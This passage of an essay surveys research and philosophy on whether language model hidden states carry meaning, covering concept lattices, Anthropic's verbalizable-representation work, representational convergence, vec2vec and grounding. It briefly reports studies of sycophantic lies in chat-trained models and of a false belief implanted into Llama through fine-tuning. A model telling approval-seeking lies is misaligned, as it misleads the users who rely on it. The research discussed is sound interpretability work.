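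Xiong proves that thresholds on attribute directions always produce a lattice. This holds for any set of directions, including random ones, because any table of objects and yes-no attributes produces a lattice, so the lattice's existence is not evidence of what a model has learned. It is more informative to test whether the lattice resembles one that people would recognise. Xiong did this for animals, plants, food, events and cognition, using the hierarchy in WordNet, a database of English words, and reports that the models' representations encode such lattices. GPT-4o supplied the attributes and labelled which objects had them, so the test partly measures agreement between language models.

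A lattice still can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because the overlap of "dog" and "man" is the same in either order. Intersections can combine attributes of one thing, but they can't assign two things to different roles.

### How much of a hidden state corresponds to words?

These methods all start from concepts that people have already named. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which instead tries to find everything in a hidden state that the model is ready to put into words. It uses the Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger used to look for words such as "false". The lens finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary by measuring how small changes in a hidden state affect the model's current and future outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts.

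The researchers then approximated each hidden state in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a sum of a small number of these word directions, typically about 25. Together, these directions explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the hidden states than the same number of random directions could.

Researchers split Claude's vector for each concept into a part made of word directions, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. The smaller part had a much larger effect on what Claude could report. When the researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, swapping the smaller part for that of another concept brought the new concept into Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, even though the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size.

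The remaining 90% or more may still be expressible in words. The lens only covers concepts that fit into a single token, so it can miss ones that take a phrase to express. The model can also hold information outside the word directions even when a word for it exists. In another experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so it must have been using information about the language that the swap had not changed.

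Pierucci and colleagues go further and suggest that models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They argue mathematically that an idealised space of hidden states has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some of them cannot be described. This is correct, but they accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any of these indescribable properties. So far, the Anthropic results show that most of the variation in hidden states lies outside the directions for single words, which is a much weaker claim.

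Even a complete list of active words would leave out how the words relate to each other. If "dog", "bit" and "man" were all active at once, the list wouldn't specify who bit whom.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If meaning had a geometry of its own, we might expect different models to learn the same one. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and models trained on either will increasingly represent the world that produced both.

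Two models can use different coordinates, or even different numbers of dimensions, so comparing their vectors number by number is pointless. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and found the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model. The score is the average overlap:

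score = number of neighbours in common / 10

An item scores 0.2 if two of the ten captions closest to its caption belong to images that are also among the ten closest to its image. Unrelated models would average about 0.01. Better language models tended to match the vision models more closely, but the scores only reached 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

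They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one word. It covers models that learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs. In the ideal case, the similarity of two items, apart from a constant, is

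log(P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)))

Suppose apples and trees each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%. If they were independent, they would appear together in 1%. The ratio of the actual rate to the independent rate is 5, and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. Every apple and every tree in this world has its own word and its own image, so the words occur together exactly as often as the images do. A text model and an image model would therefore both learn 1.6.

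Real text and images don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph. They also found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models, as one would expect if missing information partly limited it.

### Does the agreement survive better tests?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger models can look more similar simply because they are larger. Measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities among items give even unrelated models a positive score when the vectors have many dimensions and there are few items. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so they have more chances of a high score by luck.

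To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the whole search many times, and found the score τ that shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the raw score is below τ. A raw score of 0.30 with a τ of 0.25 becomes 0.07, while a raw score of 0.16 with a τ of 0.02 becomes 0.14. The lower raw score was the better evidence of agreement.

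The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall similarity, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 when agreement was measured by the overlap between nearest neighbours. As language models became more capable, they agreed more with vision models on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues called this weaker form of convergence "Aristotelian", after Plato's student.

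*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then questioned how much agreement on neighbours means in a collection of only 1,024 items. A collection that small may contain few cars, so both models place the same ones nearest to a given car. In a much larger collection, the vision model might place cars photographed from the same angle nearest, while the language model places captions about the same make of car nearest. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data didn't show this drop.

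A score of 0.008 is far above chance, since ten random picks from 15 million items would almost never match. When the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Language and vision models therefore share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend towards more agreement in better language models levelled off in recent ones.

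In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that Gröger and colleagues' local and global measures differed in more than scale. The local measure checked which items were related, while the global ones depended on numerical similarities. You, Jang and colleagues therefore built a global measure that compares links rather than distances. For each model, they connected all the items with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counted the links that two models' trees shared. After the same correction, this overlap also tended to rise with model size.

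They then gave a shared link less weight if its length differed between the two models. A link twice as long in one model as in the other keeps half its weight under the most tolerant setting and almost none under the stricter ones. Stricter settings gave weaker agreement between the models and a flatter trend with model size.

This supports the distinction between relations and distances, but the new measure is partly local. Unless there are ties, the minimum spanning tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, because at most two items can share one. Two models that agreed only on nearest neighbours would therefore share much of the tree.

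### Translating between models without a dictionary

Text models seem to have much more in common with one another. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector for purposes such as search. They translated vectors from one model's space into another's without any data on which vectors came from the same text.

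The vec2vec system maps both models' vectors into a shared space and back out. Other networks are trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator is trained to produce vectors they can't distinguish. It is also trained to preserve the similarities between pairs of texts, and to keep a vector close to the original after translating it to the other model's space and back. This is like aligning two maps of the same city that have no street names by matching their street layouts.

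To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues used it to translate a text's vector from one model's space into another's, then checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates there belonged to the same text. Between models built on different underlying networks, the closest candidate was the right one 82 to 100% of the time. The average cosine similarity to the correct vector was 0.74 to 0.87, but this measure is a poor guide to whether a translation picks out the right text. For one pair of models, a rival method had a similarity of 0.85 and almost never found the right text, while vec2vec had 0.87 and found it 95% of the time.

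The shared layout was less useful further from the training data. Jha and colleagues trained every translator on questions and answers from Wikipedia. On medical records, success ranged from 1 to 100% depending on the pair of models. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, it ranged from 0 to 72%. Training was also unstable, so the researchers reported the best of several attempts. Still, a translator can succeed at this task only if the two spaces share a good deal of structure, so its success is much more convincing evidence of shared structure than ordinary similarity scores are.

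### The world, the text or the measure?

Part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Much of the trend in overall similarity disappeared after Gröger and colleagues' correction, and much of the agreement on neighbours depended on the collection being small. But these effects can't explain the translations or the agreement on broad categories.

For text models, similar training text is enough to explain the results. Two models trained on the documents about baking cakes at 450°F would presumably learn the same wrong temperature. Agreement between text models is therefore weak evidence that they have converged on reality rather than on what people have written about it.

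The agreement between text and images is better evidence that the shared structure comes from the world. The vision model in Koepke and colleagues' main comparison, DINOv2, learned from images without captions, so it can't have picked up its categories from text. The obvious explanation for why both kinds of model separate cars from dogs is that cars and dogs exist. But people chose what to photograph and what to write about, and may have favoured the same things in both. Images from automatic cameras that nobody pointed at anything in particular would make a better test.

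The claim that models converge to reality also faces a philosophical problem. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that such a distribution isn't a representation, so representations could at most converge to an accurate representation of it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlations can't determine what a representation is about. If a hidden state responds to dogs and sometimes to wolves, it could represent dogs and sometimes misrepresent wolves as dogs, or it could correctly represent "dog or wolf". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Two models could share the same hidden structure, and therefore the same pattern of responses, and this would still not determine which of the two they represent.

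Agreement on broad categories also reveals little about whole sentences. Pictures of a dog biting a man and a man biting a dog would probably have many of the same neighbours, and so would their captions. A language model and a vision model could therefore score highly on agreement even if neither represented who was biting whom.

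## Can relations among vectors amount to meaning?

Text models trained separately can share so much structure that a program can translate between their vectors without a dictionary. According to the structural claim, meaning consists in relations of this kind. A model with the right relations would then have the meaning of "dog" even if it had never encountered one, and mathematics could fully describe the model's meanings. Linguists held a version of this view long before language models existed.

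### The company words keep

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose lectures were published in 1916, held that a word gets its value from its contrast with other words. French uses "mouton" for both the animal and its meat, while English uses "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat. "Mouton" and "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but they have different values because only "sheep" contrasts with a separate word for the meat.

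In the 1950s, the linguists Zellig Harris and John Firth gave the idea a form that people could test with text. According to their distributional hypothesis, words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, illustrate it with made-up counts of how often three words occur near three others:

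| Occurs near | dog | cat | bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wing" | 3 | 2 | 47 |
| "bark" | 77 | 4 | 10 |
| "paws" | 50 | 48 | 0 |

If each column is a vector, the cosine similarity is 0.61 between "dog" and "cat", 0.21 between "dog" and "bird", and 0.06 between "cat" and "bird". The calculation gives a sensible answer using no information about animals beyond these counts.

Bradley and colleagues, writing in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, use a result about word vectors to argue for a return to structuralism. Early word vectors came from small neural networks, so their ability to solve analogies looked mysterious. Later work showed that training such a network amounts to compressing a large table, in which each entry records how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict. Using the table directly works about as well. Bradley and colleagues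 conclude that the interesting structure was already in the text and depends little on the network.

They also compressed a table recording only which characters came before and after each of the 40 most common characters in English Wikipedia. The most important pattern separated digits from letters, and the next separated vowels from everything else. With 1,000 common English words, the same method picked out groups such as verbs, numbers and countries. A different method, which groups words that can fill the same gaps, put "could" in one class with "might" and "should" and in another with "did", "ca" and "wo", presumably because all four can come before "n't".

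Bradley and colleagues point out that vowels and digits have no meaning of their own, and that a category such as "country" falls far short of the meaning of "France". They connect these patterns to meaning through Saussure's principle that differences in form accompany differences in meaning. Structuralists look for such links by replacing one unit and seeing what else has to change. For example, replacing "it" with "they" forces "is" to become "are", while replacing "it" with "she" does not.

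If form and meaning vary together, form is excellent evidence of meaning, but this supports only the modelling claim. The structural claim also requires that meaning consist of nothing beyond the relations. Not all structuralists claim that. Crooked Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025) discusses a similar call for a return to structuralism from the literary theorist Leif Weatherby, and describes language on this approach as "a system of signs that largely refer to other signs". The word "largely" allows for signs that refer to something else.

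### Meaning as a role in reasoning

Co-occurrence is a crude kind of relation. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are close together, but someone who treated them as near-synonyms would have misunderstood both words. They differ partly in the inferences they support, such as the inference from "the soup is hot" to "the soup isn't cold".

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill built on relations of this second kind in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They drew on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from the part it plays in thinking with other concepts. Millière and Buckner summarise the argument in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). "Justice" has no clear object in the world to refer to, and "perpetual motion machine" refers to something that doesn't exist, yet both are meaningful. Their meanings seem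 to come from their connections to other concepts. People use these connections when they write, so text contains a great deal of evidence about them, and a model could learn these concepts' roles from text alone.

Experiments on hidden states can test whether a model has learned such roles, and the results so far are mixed. When Schouten and colleagues moved a premise towards "false", their truth probe gave its consequences a lower probability, as the premise's role requires. But random characters, which have no such role, also changed the output of one of their other probes. In Claude, the "Spanish" direction affected which author Claude named but not the language it wrote in, so it filled only part of the role of "Spanish".

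The best evidence for this view would be an intervention on one concept that changed all the inferences that depend on it and left other inferences unchanged. Even that would not show whether the concept's role in inference is its meaning or only accompanies it. Ned Block, one of the philosophers who developed the theory, was unsure whether conceptual role was a concept's content or only determined it. His version also included connections to perception and action, which a model trained only on text lacks.

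### The octopus on the telegraph

The best-known argument that form alone can't supply meaning comes from a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagine two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages, although it has never seen the things they write about. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them.

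Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore allow that the castaways might never notice, and ask whether the octopus's messages would mean anything even then. Many people intuitively think they wouldn't. The octopus has learned which signals follow "coconut", but apparently nothing connects its signals to coconuts.

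Bradley and colleagues reply that the argument depends on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between a linguistic form and what someone intends to communicate. On that definition, a system with access only to forms will obviously miss something. A structuralist can reject the definition, so the octopus thought experiment does little to settle the dispute.

The claim that text can teach only facts about text is easier to test, and the model that learned Othello from lists of moves is evidence against it. Its hidden states represented the board, which its training data never showed. When researchers changed the representation of a square from "yours" to "mine", the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It had learned something about the system that produced the text and was using that knowledge to predict moves.

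Othello is an unusually favourable case because it has a few fixed rules and the list of moves determines the whole board, whereas what people have written about coconuts doesn't determine everything about them. Millière and Buckner also report later work suggesting that the model relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. But even a patchy representation of the board is more than a record of which moves tend to follow which. If the hidden states had contained no trace of the board, or if changing it had made no difference, the result would have favoured Bender and Koller.

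No probe could show that the model intends to communicate anything about Othello. The result also does not explain why the states are about Othello boards rather than anything else with the same structure.

### Cold to hot, quiet to loud

Suppose a model places four words at equal steps along one direction:

| Position | Temperature | Loudness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | freezing | silent |
| 2 | cool | quiet |
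| 3 | warm | loud |
| 4 | scorching | deafening |

Someone who had only the positions could read them either way. Position 4 comes after position 3 in both columns, and position 2 lies between 1 and 3 in both. If the meaning of position 4 were only its place in the order, nothing would make it mean "scorching" rather than "deafening".

The mathematician Max Newman made the general version of this objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Suppose a structure has n positions and a relation R between them. Any n objects can be paired with those positions, one to each, in any order. We can then define a new relation, R*, that holds between two objects exactly when R holds between their positions. The objects now have the required structure, so four teacups can have the same structure as four temperatures. If any relation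 is allowed, then, saying that some objects have this structure tells us only how many there are.

An obvious response is to add more connections. "Scorching" is also connected to ovens, so the loudness reading needs something connected to "deafening" in the same way, perhaps drums. But drums don't bake bread, as ovens do. Each extra connection makes it harder to find another reading that a person would consider natural, and in a network as rich as a whole language there may be none left. Jha and colleagues' translator could match two models' vectors because this kind of richness usually left only one good way to fit the two layouts together.

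But richer structure doesn't remove the artificial readings, because Newman's recipe works for any number of relations. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later applied a similar method to whole languages. Suppose a world contains a hot soup and a cold bell. On a swapped reading, "soup" refers to the bell, "bell" refers to the soup, and "hot" applies to anything whose partner in the swap is hot, which is the bell. "The soup is hot" is still true, and so is every other sentence that is true on the normal reading. A truth probe would be equally accurate on both readings, so even a perfect truth direction couldn't show which reading was right.

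*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes a related point about the word "and". A conceptual role theorist might say that a model means "and" by the word if it infers "A and B" from A and B separately, and infers either one from "A and B". But an electronic component called an AND gate has the same pattern. Its output is on exactly when both its inputs are on, yet it might only be controlling a light. The pattern amounts to the logical "and" only if A and B can be true or false, which the pattern doesn't guarantee.

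They also imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the statistics of the text stayed the same, a model trained on English* would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. Keeping the statistics the same is hard, because if "hot" meant "loud", people would have no reason to write about burning their tongues on hot soup. But with Putnam's swap, the text could stay the same word for word. The hidden states would then be the same too, so measuring them couldn't show which of the two languages the model was trained on.

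A defender of the structural claim can respond that only relations with effects in the world count. The heat of soup burns tongues, but being the swap partner of something hot has no effect. This seems to be the right answer to Newman, but it gives up the pure structural claim, because the pattern alone doesn't determine which relations have effects. A similar restriction applies within the model. As Millière and Buckner note, structural matches are so easy to find that one counts as representation only if the system's success depends on it. The Othello model passes this test, because it makes illegal moves when its internal board is wrong.

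A weaker view survives, on which relations determine most of the meaning once something else has tied a few vectors to the world. If one vector is fixed as the temperature of ice and another as that of an oven, the structure is enough to place "cool" and "warm". Coelho Mollo and Millière mention an experiment along these lines, in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few examples that paired colour words with mixtures of red, green and blue. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take research on colours and directions as evidence that models' representations mirror the structure of what they represent. If a handful of examples is enough for a model to place all the other colours, the structure must already have been there, though the examples had to come from somewhere else.

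### The same position in two networks

A similar dispute began well before language models. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the brain represents things as positions in a space where each dimension is one neuron's activity. Two concepts are similar if their positions are close together. In the 1990s, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what could make a position in one person's brain the same concept as a position in another's. Brains differ in how many neurons they have and how those neurons are connected, so there is no reason to expect the coordinates to match.

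Matching the dimensions by what they stand for, such as blueness or height, would assume that they already have meanings, and meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. Saying that the two positions are similar isn't enough either, because any two things are similar in some respect.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell offered a reply that uses only distances. They trained small networks to classify colours, giving them different numbers of hidden units and different ways of encoding the input. They then measured the distances between the hidden states for each pair of colours and checked whether a pair that was far apart in one network was also far apart in the other. Here is a made-up example:

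| Colour | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Orange | (3, 0) | (1, 1, 4) |
| Blue | (3, 4) | (1, 5, 4) |

The networks have different numbers of dimensions and no positions in common. But in both, the distance is 3 from red to orange, 4 from orange to blue and 5 from red to blue, so the layouts are identical. In the real experiment, the distances in different networks were often highly correlated, and Churchland drew on this work to answer Fodor and Lepore.

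The measure solves the problem of different dimensions. Grindrod and colleagues give a similar reply for language models, whose dimensions usually don't stand for anything people can name. But the measure doesn't fully solve the problem of content. To compare the distances, Laakso and Cottrell had to know which state in each network went with which colour, and they knew this because they had presented the same colours to both. So the shared input partly determined which states matched, although the theory says the layout should determine this.

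Jha and colleagues' translator is better evidence for Churchland's side, because it had only the layouts to work from. If models that used words in the same way had unrelated layouts, it would be hard to argue that the layout was the meaning. The results show that a position in one system can correspond to a position in another. Fodor and Lepore were asking whether two such positions are the same concept, and someone who thinks that concepts get their content from their causes can accept every measurement and still deny that they are.

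### Does one new word change every meaning?

Philosophers call the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words holism. If it is true, changing any of these relations seems to change the meaning of every word, a problem known as instability. No two people know exactly the same words or connect them in exactly the same way, so under strict holism they would never mean the same thing by any word.

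Grindrod and colleagues tested how unstable a network of this kind is. They counted which words occurred within ten words of each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long. They then added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which is just under 1,500 words, and repeated the calculation. The similarities between "know" and its nine closest words all changed, but only slightly, and the order of the nine stayed the same. The similarity for the closest word, "understand", went from 0.9523 to 0.9528.

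"Glass" changed much more. Stein used it only twice, and Hemingway used it five times in a story set in a café. The addition changed its nearest neighbours from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter". In a larger test, the researchers trained one model on about 143 million words of Wikipedia and another on the same text plus a philosophy encyclopedia of 21 million words. The neighbours of "can" barely changed, while those of "atomism", which was rare in the Wikipedia text, changed noticeably.

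So every word's value may change, as the objection predicts, but most may change only slightly. Grindrod and colleagues argue that communication needs only similar meanings, and that its success can be a matter of degree. In their example, a guest accepts a host's offer of peas and is disappointed to get marrowfat peas. The host and guest had slightly different ideas of what "peas" covered, which neither would have noticed if the host had served something else.

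This convincingly answers the worry about communication, but it creates a problem for the structural claim. If meanings are exact patterns of distances, hardly anyone shares one. If they are approximate patterns, someone has to decide which differences matter, because the distances don't determine that. Comparing lists of neighbours also assumes that "understand" is the same word in both models. This is easy to check from the spelling, but the spelling is not part of the layout.

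Holism also makes it difficult to separate a change in meaning from a change in belief. After Slocum and colleagues trained Llama to accept that cakes bake at 450°F, the model may have had a false belief about cakes, or it may have meant something slightly different by "cake". On a strict holist view the meaning changed, so the old and new models would not be disagreeing. Researchers could measure how far the change spread through the model's internal states. If only the states related to baking had changed, that would support a moderate holism. If everything near "cake" had changed a lot, the instability objection would look stronger. But the measurements wouldn't show whether any of these changes were in meaning rather than in belief.

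### Five kinds of grounding

All of these objections ask what connects a network of relations to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière begin with a version of the question that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Imagine trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead to more Chinese words, and none would lead to a thing. A model's vectors seem to be in the same position. The question is whether they have meaning independently of the people who interpret them, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding":

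- Referential grounding connects a representation to what it is about, as the name "Paris" is connected to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and action, as "football" is connected to the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, as "bachelor" is connected to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what speakers achieve when they reach a shared understanding, for example by asking each other to clarify.
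- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as a medical program's rules about blood infections.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect representations to more representations. Even a model that links the word "dog" to a picture of a dog has only linked some vectors to other vectors, and something still has to make the picture's vectors about dogs. Xing and colleagues' finding that an emotion vector from text can change how a model labels a face is therefore evidence of sensorimotor grounding at most. In these terms, the structural claim is that relational grounding is enough. They accept this only for special cases such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences it allows.

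On this account, referential grounding requires two things. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, and the system must use that information. Second, carrying that information must be the state's function, because evolution or learning selected it for doing so. Some cells in the brain's visual areas meet both conditions: they respond to edges, later processing uses their signals, and evolution favoured them for that reason. The second condition also explains how a representation can be wrong. If an optical illusion makes the cells respond where there is no edge, they are failing to perform their function.

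Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. People's encounters with the world affect what they write, and models learn from that writing. Similarly, most people have only heard or read about enriched uranium, but their words still refer to it.

The second condition is harder to meet, since the immediate aim of a model's initial training is to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns later training, in which judges might choose the more accurate of two answers and an algorithm would make the model more likely to give answers like it. If some internal states help the model do this by tracking facts about the world, training will preserve them for that reason, so tracking those facts becomes their function. More tentatively, they suggest that training on prediction alone can have this effect in limited domains such as the game Othello.

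In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that a fairly marginal step at the end of training should determine whether there is meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states mean anything, since simple animals have states that represent things and a complex system might have none.

A more serious difficulty is that judges reward what they believe is accurate, and may also reward what they like to hear. Ying and colleagues found that chat training seemed to move sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods in the models' hidden states. If a state survives training because it tracks the judges' opinions, its function is presumably to track opinions. When the judges are right, the same training history could have favoured either accuracy or approval. To tell which, researchers would need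 cases in which judges approved of inaccurate answers or rejected accurate ones.

### Errors, histories and a lucky copy

Much of this account is testable, and Millière and Buckner describe how to test it for grammatical number. Probing and ablation first have to show that a hidden state carries the information that a subject is singular, and that the model uses this information. The next step is to look at errors. When the model wrongly produces a plural verb, the probe should also classify the subject as plural, and moving the state towards "singular" should correct the verb. That would be evidence that the error came from misrepresenting the subject rather than from a later step.

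The same test could work for facts. If a model names the wrong capital, researchers could check whether the hidden state points to the wrong city and whether correcting that state also corrects the answer. Positive results would support Coelho Mollo and Millière, and failing to find any such states in models trained for accuracy would count against them. A learned falsehood such as the baking temperature doesn't count against them, because a state can have the function of tracking the truth and still fail at it.

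But hidden states alone can't settle the question. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. Every probe and steering experiment would give the same results on both models. On their theory, only the trained model's states have content, because the other model has no history to give its states a function. Any theory that makes meaning depend on history has a similar consequence, strange as it may seem. For real models, the evidence would have to include how they were trained.

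In a later post on the Brains blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states might be about things that don't match human concepts. In that case, a direction that researchers call "truth" could represent something other than truth.

### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models can't produce meaningful sentences. They hold that a sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

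Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise by imagining that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it's a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she is talking about the equipment. Most people would still say that Sita said something false, which suggests that her intention determines what "bat" means here. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point applies to all words, since any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages. Even the meaning of "boot" depends on whether the speaker is using British or Canadian English.

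They don't require the speaker to think about any of this. An implicit intention is enough. Such an intention is a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker says. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and her concept of the animal led her to speak.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise by arguing that a model can't make this distinction, because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word refers to. That is true only of the initial vector, which attention then changes according to the surrounding text, as with "bank" near "river" or "loan". If a model's hidden states represented the animal rather than the other meaning before it wrote "bat", and replacing that concept with the other changed how it continued, the model would seem to have what they call an implicit intention. Anthropic's researchers did something similar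 when Claude was thinking of a sport, and found that replacing part of its hidden state with the corresponding part for another sport often changed which one it was ready to name.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that such a state isn't about animals or sports until something fixes its interpretation, since vectors can be interpreted in many ways. But this is Newman's problem again, which Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory is meant to solve. If the theory works, it removes much of the case for the second premise. If it fails, finding more directions in the hidden states won't solve the problem.

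No finding about hidden states can test the first premise, because it concerns what any speaker needs in order to mean something. Grindrod rejects the premise, arguing that a model's outputs can be meaningful because the model uses words from an existing public language, even if it has no mental states. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen similarly argue that someone who has read a single false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still use the name to refer to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone without that intention was a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark.

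They compare a model's output to a trail an ant has left in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. Readers can pretend that someone wrote it, and may even learn something true by doing so, but the trail itself means nothing. The comparison leaves out that the trail resembles English by coincidence, whereas a model produces English because it learned from people who were using it to say things.

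But inheriting words from people can't explain every case. Millière and Buckner describe how models also seem to invent names, such as names for parts of a picture they have drawn with keyboard characters. The training data contain no earlier use of such a name for that part, so the model has no reference to inherit. If researchers found a hidden state that linked the new name to one part of the drawing, and changing that state made the model use the name for a different part, this would be evidence that the model was doing more than passing on other people's references.

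## If mathematics describes meaning well, is meaning itself mathematical?

A theory of grounding can explain what makes a hidden state about dogs without settling what kind of thing the meaning of "dog" is. On the identity claim, it is a mathematical object, such as a vector or a function. People who cite the experiments in support of this seldom set out their reasoning in steps, but it seems to go like this:

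1. Language models represent abstract concepts as directions in the space of their hidden states.
2. These representations explain the models' competence with meaning.
3. Whatever explains competence with meaning shares the nature of meaning.
4. So meaning is mathematical.

### What the first two premises get right

Premise 1 would be trivial if it meant only that models represent concepts with numbers. Every digital file consists of numbers, including photographs of dogs, but this doesn't show that dogs are numbers. Finding some mathematical description of a language is also too easy to prove much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011), any language can have a semantics that computes the meaning of each phrase from the meanings of its parts, if we allow a strange enough grammar or strange enough meanings.

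The structure inside language models is notable because it is simple and affects what they do, and digital storage guarantees neither property. A zip file of a film review still contains the reviewer's opinion, because anyone can unpack it and read it, but a weighted sum of the file's numbers would almost certainly fail to separate positive reviews from negative ones. A weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's hidden states often succeeds, even on new reviews, and moving the hidden states along the direction defined by those weights can change the model's answer.

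In this stronger form, premise 1 is true of some concepts but not others. Models represent the days of the week in a circle, for example, and truth seems to involve a range of directions. This hardly matters to the argument, because circles are as mathematical as lines.

Premise 2 also has some support. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains why vectors help a model predict text. A table with a separate probability for every ten-word sequence from a 100,000-word vocabulary would need 10⁵⁰ entries, too many to estimate from any amount of text. If related words have similar vectors, what a model learns from a sentence about cats carries over to similar sentences about dogs. But directions explain only part of what models can do. Attention also has to connect the right words, for example to keep track of who bit whom.

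The premise also assumes that models are competent with meaning, not just with text. Grindrod (2026) makes a similar assumption in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* and admits that it is controversial. The rest of the argument is worth testing even if we grant this assumption.

### Numbers made of wood

A shopkeeper with an abacus can add large numbers, and the positions of the beads explain how. If whatever explains an ability had to share the nature of what the ability is about, numbers would be made of wood, like the beads. Meaning would also be biological, since neurons explain how people understand and express it. A list of numbers can describe the activity of neurons, but it can describe the weather too, so appealing to that description only brings back the trivial version of premise 1.

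The beads do share some structure with numbers, because sliding them together mirrors addition. This suggests a weaker version of premise 3, that whatever explains competence with a subject shares some of its structure. The weaker premise is plausible, but it shows only that meaning shares some structure with the vectors. The structural claim requires a further premise, that meaning is nothing more than this structure. The identity claim also requires that the structure, or something that has it, is a mathematical object and is what "dog" means. The experiments establish neither of these further premises, so the argument depends almost entirely on premise 3.

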